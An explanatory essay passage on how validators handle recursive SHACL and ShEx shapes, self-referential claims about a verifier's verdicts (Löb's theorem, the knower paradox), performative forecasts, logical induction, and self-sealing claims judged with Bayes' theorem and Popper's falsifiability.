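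The greatest fixed point suits rules about safety. Suppose a node is safe if it is not the node *a* and all its arrows lead to safe nodes. The rule is meant to pick out the nodes from which no path leads to *a*. If two other nodes point only to each other, neither has a path to *a*, and the greatest fixed point marks both as safe. The least fixed point marks neither as safe, because each could be marked only after the other.

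A language that offers only one of the methods can still express most of what the other can. For example, a language with only least fixed points can define "safe" by first defining "can reach *a*", which is true of *a* itself and of any node with an arrow to a node that can reach *a*. "Safe" then means "cannot reach *a*". *Common Foundations for Recursive Shape Languages* (Ahmetaj, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of translation works for every stratified schema in a simple core language. The translation swaps "and" with "or" and "some" with "all", and the nodes that conform under one method are then exactly those that don't conform under the other. The paper uses the same principle to show that large parts of ShEx with greatest fixed points and SHACL with least fixed points can express the same conditions.

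### Nodes that depend on another node's failure

Now take the rule "A node conforms if it points to a node that does not conform." Its effect depends entirely on the data.

| Arrows in the data | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|
| From *a* to *b* | One: only *a* conforms |
| From *a* to *b* and from *b* to *a* | Two: only *a* conforms, or only *b* does |
| From *a* to itself | None |

In the first row, *b* points to nothing, so it fails and *a* conforms. In the second, each node conforms exactly when the other doesn't, as with the claims P and Q in the first section. The third row is the liar paradox, because its node conforms exactly when it doesn't. If the arrows stand for moves in a game, the rule for conforming is the same as the earlier rule for winning positions.

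Choosing the smallest or largest assignment doesn't help with the two-node loop, because its two solutions each contain a different single node, so neither solution is a subset of the other. A program that starts with neither node marked as conforming will next mark both, then neither, and so on forever.

Sensible rules can produce the same problem when applied to unusual data. In another example from Okulmus and Šimkus, a professor is an employee who mentors a student, and a student is either someone listed as a student in the data or an employee who is not a professor. Alex is an employee whose only recorded mentee is Alex. Alex is therefore a professor exactly if Alex is a student, and a student exactly if Alex is not a professor. Blake, another employee, mentors a listed student and so is clearly a professor. But a validator that looks for a consistent assignment for the whole graph finds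 none, and it fails Blake because of Alex's record.

Corman, Reutter and Savković proposed letting a validator leave some claims without a value, which solves Blake's problem. Okulmus and Šimkus object that the proposal still accepts circular support like Drew's. They apply the well-founded semantics to SHACL instead. Their approach rejects Drew, accepts Blake and leaves undefined only the claims that Alex is a professor and that Alex is a student. A target passes only if the validator can derive that it conforms, so Alex would fail as a target for either shape.

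### What existing validators do

Ahmetaj and colleagues tested three validators for ShEx and five for SHACL. Many other SHACL validators reject recursive shapes or print a warning, so the researchers chose ones that would run them. Validators report only whether the data as a whole passes, not which nodes they counted as conforming to which shapes, so the researchers designed eight tests on which different readings of recursion lead to different verdicts. Besides the two fixed points, they considered a "brave" reading, under which data passes if at least one consistent assignment satisfies the targets, and a "cautious" one, under which every consistent assignment must satisfy them. The graphs had at most five nodes and edges, and each validator had five seconds per test.

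| Validator | Verdicts on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| rudof, Jena and ShEx-S, for ShEx | All match the greatest fixed point |
| Jena, for SHACL | Eight passes |
| pySHACL and SHACL-S | Seven passes each, and one error, crash or timeout |
| rudof, for SHACL | Five passes, and three errors, crashes or timeouts |
| TopBraid, for SHACL | Four match the least fixed point, the other four the greatest |

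Under the brave reading, the data passes in all eight tests, which matches every verdict given by the SHACL validators other than TopBraid. Two of the tests show why this reading is risky. Both use the safety rule above on the same graph, in which the nodes *c* and *d* lead into a loop that never reaches *a*. One test checks whether *c* and *d* are safe, and the other checks whether they conform to a shape defined as "not safe". Four of the five SHACL validators answered yes to both. This need not be a bug, because a brave validator may use a different assignment for each question, but a system that stored both answers as facts would contain a contradiction.

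The most varied results came from two shapes that refer to each other at the same node. A node has each shape if it has the other and an outgoing arrow. The arrows in this test form no loop, so checking the data for loops would not have revealed the problem. Of the five SHACL validators, Jena accepted the data, TopBraid rejected it, and the other three gave no verdict.

Five further tests covered particular features, and four of them used rules that are not stratified. ShEx forbids such rules, and rudof and ShEx-S rejected them. Jena's ShEx validator ran them and in one test accepted two nodes as conforming to both a shape and its negation, which Ahmetaj and colleagues suspect is a bug. All five SHACL validators correctly rejected the data in that test. They also returned a verdict for the rule about pointing to a nonconforming node, on a chain of nodes and on a two-node loop. The researchers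 counted any verdict on the chain or loop as a success because neither fixed point is defined for such rules.

Tests like these can show that a validator does not follow a given reading, but eight matching verdicts do not prove that it does. The tests rule out the least fixed point for all five SHACL validators. In the simplest test, a node points to itself and the rule requires it to point to a conforming node. The node fails under the least fixed point, but every validator passed it. If the W3C adopted least fixed points, all five developers would have to change their validators, and some data that now passes would fail.

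The ShEx validators may agree with one another because their developers had the same tests. Boneva (2018) told the ShEx community that its specification, too, did not explicitly define how recursive shapes should treat data with loops. But the official test suite contained such cases, so any validator that passed it already handled them as intended. Ahmetaj and colleagues suggest adding their tests to SHACL's suite once the W3C has chosen a meaning for recursion.

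### How long each reading takes

Both fixed points are quick to compute when the schema stays the same and only the data grows. Each round of the computation settles at least one more pair of node and shape, so a graph with 1,000 nodes and a schema with ten shapes need at most 10,000 rounds, plus one to confirm that nothing changes. The brave reading is NP-complete even for a fixed schema. Ahmetaj and colleagues prove this with a reduction from a classic NP-complete problem, which is to color the nodes of a graph with three colors so that no arrow joins two nodes of the same color. A schema of the following kind is enough:

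1. A node is red if it is red, green if it is green, and blue if it is blue.
2. A node is well colored if it has one of these colors and points to no node with that color.
3. Every node must be well colored.

The three rules in line 1 are truth-tellers, so a brave validator can treat each node as having or lacking each color. The data passes if and only if some such assignment properly colors the whole graph, so the validator has to search for one. The least fixed point gives no node any color and the greatest gives every node all three, so neither involves a search.

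This schema is stratified because the rule in line 2 negates only the colors defined below it. Stratification therefore prevents paradoxes but doesn't make it fast to search through all consistent assignments. Corman, Reutter and Savković found in 2018 that validation under this kind of reading is NP-hard, and Okulmus and Šimkus note that this holds even for stratified rules. Validation under the well-founded semantics avoids the search and takes polynomial time, even if the schema grows along with the data.

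The same is true of the two fixed points in SHACL, but not in ShEx. A ShEx rule can require a validator to divide a node's arrows among several patterns, and finding a suitable division can be hard if the rule is long. ShEx validation is therefore NP-hard when the schema can grow, whichever fixed point the validator uses.

Ahmetaj and colleagues recommend the least fixed point for SHACL. It avoids the search, allows translation to and from much of ShEx, and is already standard in Datalog and related languages. On stratified schemas it agrees with the well-founded semantics. The two differ on schemas such as the one about professors and students, in which "professor" depends on "student" and "student" depends on "not professor". A validator that requires stratification rejects that schema regardless of the data, whereas Blake passes under the well-founded semantics.

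### Ban recursion or define it

People working on SHACL noticed the problem before the first version came out. W3C's *ISSUE-66* records a complaint that validation might never finish on data with loops. In March 2015 Eric Prud'hommeaux suggested that a validator keep track of the node-shape pairs it had already visited, and he asked whether stratification could handle negation. Such a validator would need a default verdict, like the guarded program in the first section. Alice and Bob would pass if the default were "conforms" and fail if it were "does not conform".

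Patel-Schneider (2015) replied that stratification would not help much, because he thought that in the most common rules combining recursion with negation, a shape depends on its own negation. He argued that such rules can have several solutions, and that working through all of them can take a lot of computation. His example has just one solution because its only arrow goes from *a* to *b*, but the argument holds if *b* also points back to *a*. He concluded that SHACL should not allow recursive shapes at all.

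The later complexity results support his point about the computation required. His case against stratification is weaker, because he gave no figures on how often unstratified rules occur, and stratified rules can express useful conditions such as reachability and safety. The three uses of recursion that scotthenninger calls legitimate in the 2026 proposal contain no negation. They describe people whose managers are also people, departments and employees whose shapes refer to each other, and folders that contain folders.

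The 2017 standard neither banned recursion nor defined its behavior. In September 2025, Knublauch, an editor of the standard, asked the working group to make the behavior consistent and predictable in *Define/clarify handling of recursive shapes* (Knublauch, 2025). According to the minutes in W3C's *Data Shapes WG* (2026), a participant said at a meeting on 27 April 2026 that recursion should be part of the core specification, and the chair answered that somebody would first have to work it into the document.

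Three days later, scotthenninger proposed a profile, an optional restricted version of SHACL, that forbids recursive shapes, arguing that users who need every validator to return the same verdict would accept a less expressive language. The latest version of the profile, in W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Profiling* (2026), a working draft dated 4 December, bans every cycle of references between shapes. The core specification still permits recursion and allows validators to handle it differently, so the profile protects only those who use it.

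Because the ban applies only to the schema, it rejects the shapes for managers and folders even if nobody's data contains a loop. It also depends on a complete list of the ways one shape can refer to another. An earlier draft by the Data Shapes Working Group included a query that finds cycles by following seven kinds of reference, and the December draft lists ten. One of the three additions is `sh:memberShape`, which applies a shape to the members of a list. The earlier query would have missed a cycle that ran through it.

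SHACL 1.2 has a separate part for rules that derive new facts, and there the group has considered stratification instead of a ban. Seaborne (2025), in *[Rules] Stratification*, asked that the specification define stratification and include an algorithm for numbering the layers. Seaborne also described a finer test that would admit more rules, but doubted that it was worth the added complexity when authors could rewrite rules that failed the simpler test.

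A cycle check can trigger extra protection instead of a refusal. *A two-layered Approach to Cope with Recursion in SHACL Repairs* (David, 2026) uses one this way for a program that repairs invalid data by adding and deleting facts. Suppose every student must be enrolled in a course and every course must have an enrolled student. If a course has no student, the program creates one, then creates a course for that student, then another student for the new course, and never stops. A student already in the data could have filled the gap, but the program's design requires a new value for every missing fact.

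David's first layer checks the schema for cycles that could cause this. If it finds one that also involves nodes in the data, the second layer makes the program choose its new values from a fixed, finite list, so the repair has to end. All other repairs run without the restriction.

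## Claims about the verifier's own verdicts and reliability

Claims in ordinary language can mention the verifier that checks them, unlike SHACL shapes, which can refer to one another but never mention their validator. The rejection claim, "The verifier will reject this claim", concerns a single verdict, while "Whatever this verifier accepts is true" concerns all of them. A filter that looks for cycles among mentions of truth admits the first claim and can easily miss the second.

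### The rejection claim

Let V be a verifier that always stops and returns either "true" or "false", where "false" counts as rejecting the claim. Suppose claims can refer to V, for example by its product name or by quoting its code, and let R be the claim "V will return 'false' on R".

- **V returns "true".** Then V has not returned "false" on R, so R is false, and V has accepted a false claim.
- **V returns "false".** Then R is true, and V has rejected a true claim.

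V has no other verdict available, so it gets R wrong. The proof doesn't depend on how V works, so it applies equally to a solver, a language model or a panel of experts. Choosing the verdict by coin toss doesn't help, because R is about whichever verdict V actually returns.

Unlike the liar, R is not paradoxical, because whether V returned "false" is an ordinary fact recorded in V's log. A second verifier could run V on R, read the result and judge R correctly. V can't do the same, because running a copy of itself on R would start an endless recursion. If V wrongly returns "true" on R and later reasons from both its accepted claims and its log, it can derive the contradiction that it returned both "false" and "true" on R.

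A third verdict, "declined", removes the error. The table compares the rejection claim with two close relatives.

| Verdict | "The verifier will reject this claim" | "The verifier will not accept this claim" | "The verifier will accept this claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| False | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Declined | No error; the claim is false | No error; the claim is true | No error; the claim is false |

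A verifier that declines a claim has not called it true or false, so it can't be mistaken. If it declines the claim in the middle column, a user can work out that the claim is true, but the verifier can't call it true without making it false. Any verifier that never errs therefore leaves at least one true claim unaccepted. The claim in the right-hand column is the truth-teller's counterpart, because any definite verdict on it is correct and only the verifier's design determines which one it gets.

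The remedy fails if a later program treats "declined" as "false", because the whole system then has only two verdicts again and the proof applies to it. A claim about the filter's own decision causes the same problem at the filtering step. Claims about past verdicts, such as "The verifier rejected claim 4071 yesterday", are harmless because the verifier can look them up.

In 2025, cryptographers exploited a related weakness. They got a verifier to accept a false statement that contained the function the verifier used to generate its challenges, which are the test questions it sends to a prover.

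### The knower paradox

Philosophy has a similar puzzle about knowledge. Let K be the sentence "Nobody knows that K is true". The argument relies on the principles that people can know only what is true and that a proof gives knowledge of what it proves.

1. Suppose somebody knows K. Then K is true, so nobody knows K, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Therefore nobody knows K. But that is K itself, and step 1 has just proved it.
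3. A proof gives knowledge, so somebody now knows K, which contradicts step 2.

Thomas Bradwardine discussed a version of this paradox in the fourteenth century, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague rediscovered it in 1960 and named it.

Replacing "somebody knows" with "V accepts" turns K into "V does not accept K", the claim in the middle column of the table. The two principles become "V accepts only true claims" and "V accepts whatever it can prove". A good verifier may satisfy both without contradiction. But Step 1 relies on the first principle, so V can carry out the argument only if it takes its own reliability as a premise. If it does, it proves K, accepts K and thereby makes K false.

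Knowledge is hard to define, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a unique and unproblematic meaning, so logicians could turn the puzzle into theorems.

### "Whatever this verifier accepts is true"

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check, and suppose that T includes ordinary arithmetic. T can then express statements about its own proofs, because numbers can encode them. Two theorems limit what T can prove about itself:

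- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).** If T is consistent, T does not prove that T is consistent.
- **Löb's theorem (1955).** If T proves "If T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem is the more general of the two. Its proof is short if we write □X for "T proves X" and take three facts about T for granted:

- (a) If T proves X, then T proves □X.
- (b) T proves that if □(if X, then Y) and □X, then □Y.
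- (c) T proves that if □X, then □□X.

Now assume that T proves "If □P, then P".

1. By the diagonal lemma from the second section, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "If □S, then P".
2. So T proves: if S, then (if □S, then P).
3. By (a), T proves that it has a proof of the statement in step 2. Using (b) twice, T proves: if □S, then (if □□S, then □P).
4. By (c), T proves: if □S, then □□S. Together with step 3, this gives: if □S, then □P.
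5. By assumption, T proves: if □P, then P. Together with step 4, this gives: if □S, then P.
6. The statement in step 5 is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
7. By (a), T proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves P.

S is the Curry claim with "T proves" in place of "is true". The Curry derivation in the first section could prove anything because release always allows the step from "K is true" to K. Provability has no such general rule, but the assumption supplies the one instance that step 5 needs. The argument therefore proves P only when T proves "if T proves P, then P".

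Gödel's theorem follows when P is "1 = 2". T can refute "1 = 2", so in T the statement "If T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" is equivalent to "T does not prove 1 = 2", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1 = 2.

To prove that everything it proves is true, T would have to prove "If T proves P, then P is true" for every P, including the false ones, and it would then prove every P. A consistent system can prove this conditional only for claims it already proves, such as "2 + 2 = 4", where the conditional follows trivially. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can't prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about coloring sets of numbers. It therefore can't even prove that the theorem would be true if Peano arithmetic proved it.

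A verifier that accepts "Whatever this verifier accepts is true" and reasons from it can derive "If this verifier accepts that the bridge can carry forty tonnes, then the bridge can carry forty tonnes". By Löb's argument, it will then accept that the bridge can carry forty tonnes, and by the same argument it will also accept that the bridge can't. Two separate claims can have the same effect. "Version 4 accepts only true claims" looks like a remark about some piece of software, and "This verifier runs version 4 of its software" is harmless alone, but a verifier that reasons from both can derive that whatever it accepts is true.

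A verifier that endorses its own verdicts risks collapse only when the endorsement covers proofs that use the endorsement itself. Suppose that every theorem of T is true, and let T₁ be T plus the axiom "T is consistent". T₁ is also consistent, and it proves that T is consistent but not that T₁ is. A verifier can therefore reason from "Every claim this verifier accepted before today is true" without running into Löb's theorem, because that claim only repeats a fixed list of claims the verifier had already accepted, including any mistakes.

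### Ways to trust a verifier

People can still have good reasons to trust a verifier, and a stronger outside system can sometimes prove its consistency. Standard set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But this proof helps only people who already trust set theory. Set theory can prove everything that Peano arithmetic can, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, set theory would be too, and it would prove every statement, including the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

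A small, separately verified checker reduces how much people have to trust. A large program can search for a proof by any method, even an unreliable one, if it writes out the proof for a short program to check line by line. People can read the short program and use another system to prove that it follows its rules. Independently written checkers guard against remaining mistakes. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because T itself can prove "If the checker accepts P, then T proves P". But T can't in general prove "If T proves P, then P", so a verified checker gives no assurance that the rules are consistent.

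Designers can also limit a verifier's endorsement of its own verdicts to named kinds of claim. If the verifier must accept the endorsement itself, limiting the subject matter isn't enough. "Whatever this verifier accepts about word counts is true" covers the false claim "This sentence has nine words", and by Löb's theorem, a verifier that proves "If this verifier can prove that claim, the claim is true" will also prove the claim. The endorsement should also name the method. The verifier can prove "Whatever the word-counting routine returns is correct" from the routine's short code, without referring to its own proofs.

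Limiting proof length also works. For any claim P and number n, T can prove "If T has a proof of P with at most n symbols, then P". If such a proof exists, T proves P. If none exists, T can prove that by checking the finitely many candidates.

### Checking one's own interpretation of rules

A company might want a language model to confirm that it has understood the rules it works under. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studies a formal version of this task, which is to decide whether a statement accurately describes its own semantic properties. The statement contains ambiguous terms with two possible senses each, and constraints limit which senses can occur together. An example has three terms:

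| Term | One sense | The other sense |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

Providing what users request rules out "don't record conversations", because good responses need the conversation history. Actively correcting misconceptions requires the "best interests" sense of "helpful". Five of the eight combinations of senses satisfy both of these constraints.

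Young proves that deciding whether any combination of senses works is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into this one. A 3-SAT problem is a list of three-part "or" conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two senses, one for each value, and each condition becomes a constraint. The statement to verify is then, in effect, "Some choice of senses for the terms of this statement satisfies all its constraints", which is true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

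The self-reference doesn't cause the difficulty, because the same claim from an outsider, "Those constraints can all be satisfied together", would be just as hard to check. The statement's truth depends on the constraints, not on its own truth value or anyone's verdict, so it is self-description, like the word-count claim, but harder to check. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system is less able than an outsider to check its own interpretation.

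The formal model limits each term to two senses, which Young argues makes little difference because several two-way choices can encode a choice among many senses. The model also leaves out context, rules that refer back to how an earlier rule was handled, and conditions of the form "for every sense of this term there is a sense of that one". Young conjectures that these would make the problem harder still. A more serious omission is whether the chosen senses are the ones the rule writers intended. Young proposes also testing whether all the permitted interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. The example fails this test for all three terms, but passing it would not guarantee the intended senses, because even a single permitted interpretation could be wrong.

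Young also infers that if a system responds quickly to complex rules, it can't have verified them completely. NP-completeness doesn't support this for any particular set of rules, because it concerns only how the time needed for the worst cases grows with the size of the problem. A computer can try every combination of senses for twenty terms in roughly a second. Young's advice on writing rules is more useful. If each rule has the form "when these conditions hold, this sense applies", a verifier can work from one rule to the next without searching, much as it works upwards through the layers of a stratified batch.

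### Forecasts that change what they predict

V's verdict on R affects only the truth of R, but when people act on verdicts, a verdict can change facts in the outside world. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and increases the traffic. Predictions can also fulfil themselves, as when a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks on it as a result.

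The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a published forecast can allow for its own effect. For example, a high forecast might make voters complacent, so that turnout equals 0.8 minus half the published forecast.

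| Published forecast | Resulting turnout |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |

The correct forecast f solves f = 0.8 − f/2, which gives f = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. In the first four rows, each forecast is the turnout that the previous one produced, and the error halves every time, so repeating this correction would bring the forecast ever closer to f. Repeated correction may not converge for other relationships between forecast and turnout. If turnout were 1 minus the forecast, the correct forecast would be 0.5, but a forecaster who started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

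In general, let R(x) be the outcome when the published forecast is x, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, that is enough to guarantee that some forecast comes true. The difference R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1, so without jumps it must equal zero somewhere, and there the outcome matches the forecast. Such a forecast is a fixed point, like a consistent assignment of truth values.

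This theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a traffic service can publish only "jam" or "no jam", and drivers always respond in a way that proves it wrong. Neither forecast can be correct, just as neither verdict on the rejection claim is correct. If the service instead publishes a probability p, and the chance of a jam is then 1 − p, a forecast of one half is correct.

#### Finding a correct forecast

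Critics have mostly disputed whether the theorem applies in practice. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers established only a possibility, and reports that some authors think social responses are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies. Turnout does move in jumps, since it changes by whole voters, but if each of 10,000 voters reacts at a different forecast, some forecast will still be right to within one voter. The objection matters more when many people react at the same point. If everyone drives when the published probability of a jam is below one half and stays at home otherwise, no published probability is correct.

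Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data.

A correct forecast may also exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast. In the turnout example, if only half the voters believe the forecast, turnout is 0.8 minus a quarter of the forecast. The correct forecast is then 0.64, and publishing 0.533 would lead to a turnout of 0.667.

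In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If a correct unpublished forecast is possible and enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam do, then a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. When everyone follows the crowd, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it.

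Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to make forecasts without knowing the response function or assuming that it is continuous. The forecaster publishes a forecasting rule, observes what happens, adjusts the rule and repeats this *n* times. For each later forecast, the forecaster picks one of the *n* past rules at random. These forecasts are right on average, both overall and on a chosen set of finer tests, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

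Randomness helps in the example of the drivers who all react at one half. If the service publishes 0.49 or 0.51 each day with equal chances, jams occur only on the 0.49 days. These are about half of all days, which matches the average forecast of one half. But a critic who looked only at the 0.49 days would find a jam on every one. The algorithms that Perdomo uses therefore guarantee success only on tests that don't distinguish sharply between nearly equal forecasts.

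Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass all such tests and still be useless. Suppose that a bank fails with whatever probability the forecaster publishes. A forecast of one half is then calibrated, but it doesn't help depositors tell whether the bank will fail. A forecast of zero is also calibrated, and it makes the outcome certain because it keeps the bank open. Every forecast in between is calibrated too, so the forecaster can't use calibration to choose among them. The forecaster's choice partly determines whether the bank fails, just as the verifier's verdict determines whether "The verifier will accept this claim" is true.

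Most verdicts have no such power. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction market odds influence events most when they are public, lasting and credible, and that they influence donors, journalists and political insiders much more than ordinary voters.

### A market in claims about its own prices

Probabilities also help with claims about the verifier's internal state. A logical inductor is a program that assigns mathematical sentences prices between 0 and 1 dollar and revises those prices each day as it computes. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, so its price serves as a probability. The definition in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires that no efficiently computable trader can reliably make money by trading against these prices.

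*Logical Induction* (2016) considers the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents", with one such sentence for each day. If the price that day is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If it is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell, so no price is exactly right. The paper proves that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. It gets so close that traders can't tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on, and to them the sentence looks 80 percent likely to be true. After the day has passed, anyone with enough computing power can work out the price and check whether the sentence was true.

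The traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so they can't exploit arbitrarily small differences. The program can then set each day's prices using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the many-variable version of the argument about turnout.

A logical inductor also has limited self-trust. Suppose it works from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and these are consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "No proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches one dollar as n grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on proof length, settles strictly between zero and one dollar. Roughly, conditional on later giving a claim a probability above 95 percent, the inductor already gives it a probability of at least 95 percent. Paradoxical sentences such as "My future price will be below 50 cents"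 are an exception. Conditional on the future price being exactly 50 cents, the inductor gives this sentence a probability close to zero, because the sentence would then be false.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, to endless sequences of similar claims, and *Logical Induction* gives no limit on how many days the prices need to settle. They do not cover a single rejection claim. A probability also stops helping if the system rounds it. A verifier that returns "true" when its probability for the rejection claim is above one half and "false" otherwise again has only two verdicts, and whichever it returns will be wrong. It can avoid this error by returning "declined" for a band of probabilities around one half, but only if its probability for the rejection claim falls within that band.

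## Claims that count every objection as support

The sealed claim, "Anyone who disputes this claim thereby confirms it", passes every structural filter described so far and can be assumed either true or false without contradiction. It causes problems in how a verifier uses evidence.

A claim is self-sealing if its wording makes evidence against it count as evidence for it. In practice, such wording is usually attached to a factual claim, as in "The Acme plant hid a chemical leak, and anyone who denies it is part of the cover-up." Suppose a verifier looks for documents about Acme and finds the company's denial, a regulator's report finding no leak, and a newspaper's correction. If it uses the second half of the claim to interpret them, it counts all three as evidence of the leak. No document could then have changed its verdict, even though the verifier stops on time and derives no contradiction.

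### What a denial can show

A denial can support the claim it denies, within limits. Suppose the verifier starts by giving the leak a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that companies that have hidden a leak deny it 90 percent of the time, and that wrongly accused companies do so 60 percent of the time and otherwise ignore the accusation. Out of 1,000 such accusations, one would expect:

| | Company denies it | Company stays silent | Total |
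|---|---|---|---|
| Leak hidden | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No leak hidden | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Share with a hidden leak | 27% | 6% | 20% |

A denial raises the probability from 0.2 to 180/660, or about 0.27. Silence lowers it to 20/340, or about 0.06. This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. If H is the claim and D the denial, then

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) / P(D) = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

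The original 0.2 is the average of the two new probabilities, weighted by how often each response occurs:

P(H) = P(D) × P(H given D) + P(not D) × P(H given not D).

The probability of a claim before anyone responds is a weighted average of its probability after a denial and its probability after silence, so it can't be lower than both. If a denial raises the probability, silence must lower it, and nobody can coherently count both as support. The same holds for any observation and its absence.

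Whether a denial raises or lowers the probability of guilt depends on how often guilty companies deny accusations compared with innocent ones, and self-sealing claims leave out this comparison. "Of course they would deny it" is true of guilty companies, but it may be just as true of innocent ones. If both deny accusations equally often, a denial leaves the probability at 0.2. If innocent companies deny them 90 percent of the time and guilty ones only 60 percent, a denial lowers it to about 0.14 and silence raises it to 0.5.

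Repeated denials don't help the believer much either. With the figures in the table, each independent denial multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while each silence divides them by four. One silence therefore cancels more than three denials. Ten newspapers that print the same press release count as one denial, because their reports aren't independent.

### Theories that fit every observation

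Karl Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, traced his interest in this problem to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child's case to him, Adler attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper asked how he could be sure, and Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases in the same way, so none of them had tested the theory.

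Popper compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. According to Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their courage. According to Freud's, the first suffered from repression and the second had redirected his impulses to a better end. If a theory makes each act just as likely as its rivals do, seeing either act doesn't change the theory's probability. Marxists could also attribute disagreement with their theory to class interest, and psychoanalysts could attribute it to untreated repressions.

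Unlike these theories, Einstein's theory of gravitation made a prediction that observation could have refuted. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could have found them in their usual positions during the eclipse of 1919. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that confirmations count only if the theory could have failed the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his further condition that people must agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

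Agreeing beforehand matters because people find ways to protect a belief afterwards. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), which draws on joint work with Johan Braeckman, distinguishes two kinds of protection. An immunizing strategy is an argument that supporters bring in from outside to shield a belief from evidence or criticism. An epistemic defense mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief itself. The two can be hard to separate, since an excuse that supporters repeat long enough may become part of the belief.

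Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted that Christ would visibly return in 1873–74. When he did not, they argued that he had returned as an invisible spirit. A water diviner left his failures out of his results, explaining that his powers had not been working at those times and he had only been guessing. This turns three successes in ten attempts into three out of three. A filter that checked only the original claims, "Christ will return in 1874" and "I can find water", would have let both through, because the explanations that protected them were added only after the evidence came in.

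Conspiracy theories, by contrast, often have a built-in way to count objections as support. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) lists the usual moves: someone planted the contrary evidence, someone bribed the witness, or the investigators who found nothing were in on the plot. Boudry and Hofhuis (2024), in *On epistemic black holes*, use that name for belief systems about intelligent agents who deliberately avoid detection. Such systems predict that evidence in their favor will be missing.

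By the averaging rule, this prediction has a cost. If the absence of incriminating memos supports the plot, the discovery of one must count against it. But conspiracy theorists, as Boudry describes them, start from traces that the plotters failed to hide. They can coherently count such traces as support, or the lack of them, but not both. (A gap can still be informative if the documents should have existed anyway, such as one missing month in a complete set of safety logs.)

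### Rescues and what they cost

Popper's test is too strict if a filter applies it to single claims. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later Quine, pointed out that observations test a claim only together with other assumptions. A clean water sample counts against the leak only if the laboratory didn't mix up its bottles. When astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, some kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper himself accepted that a single contrary observation is never enough in practice to refute a theory.

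The philosopher Imre Lakatos described every scientific research program as having a "protective belt" of such extra assumptions around its central claims. Boudry follows him in objecting to an added assumption only when it protects the theory without leading to anything new. Astronomers could use the assumption of an unseen planet to work out where to point their telescopes. The assumption that the investigators were bribed can be similarly useful if it leads somebody to examine their bank accounts, but not if the believer would also explain away clean accounts.

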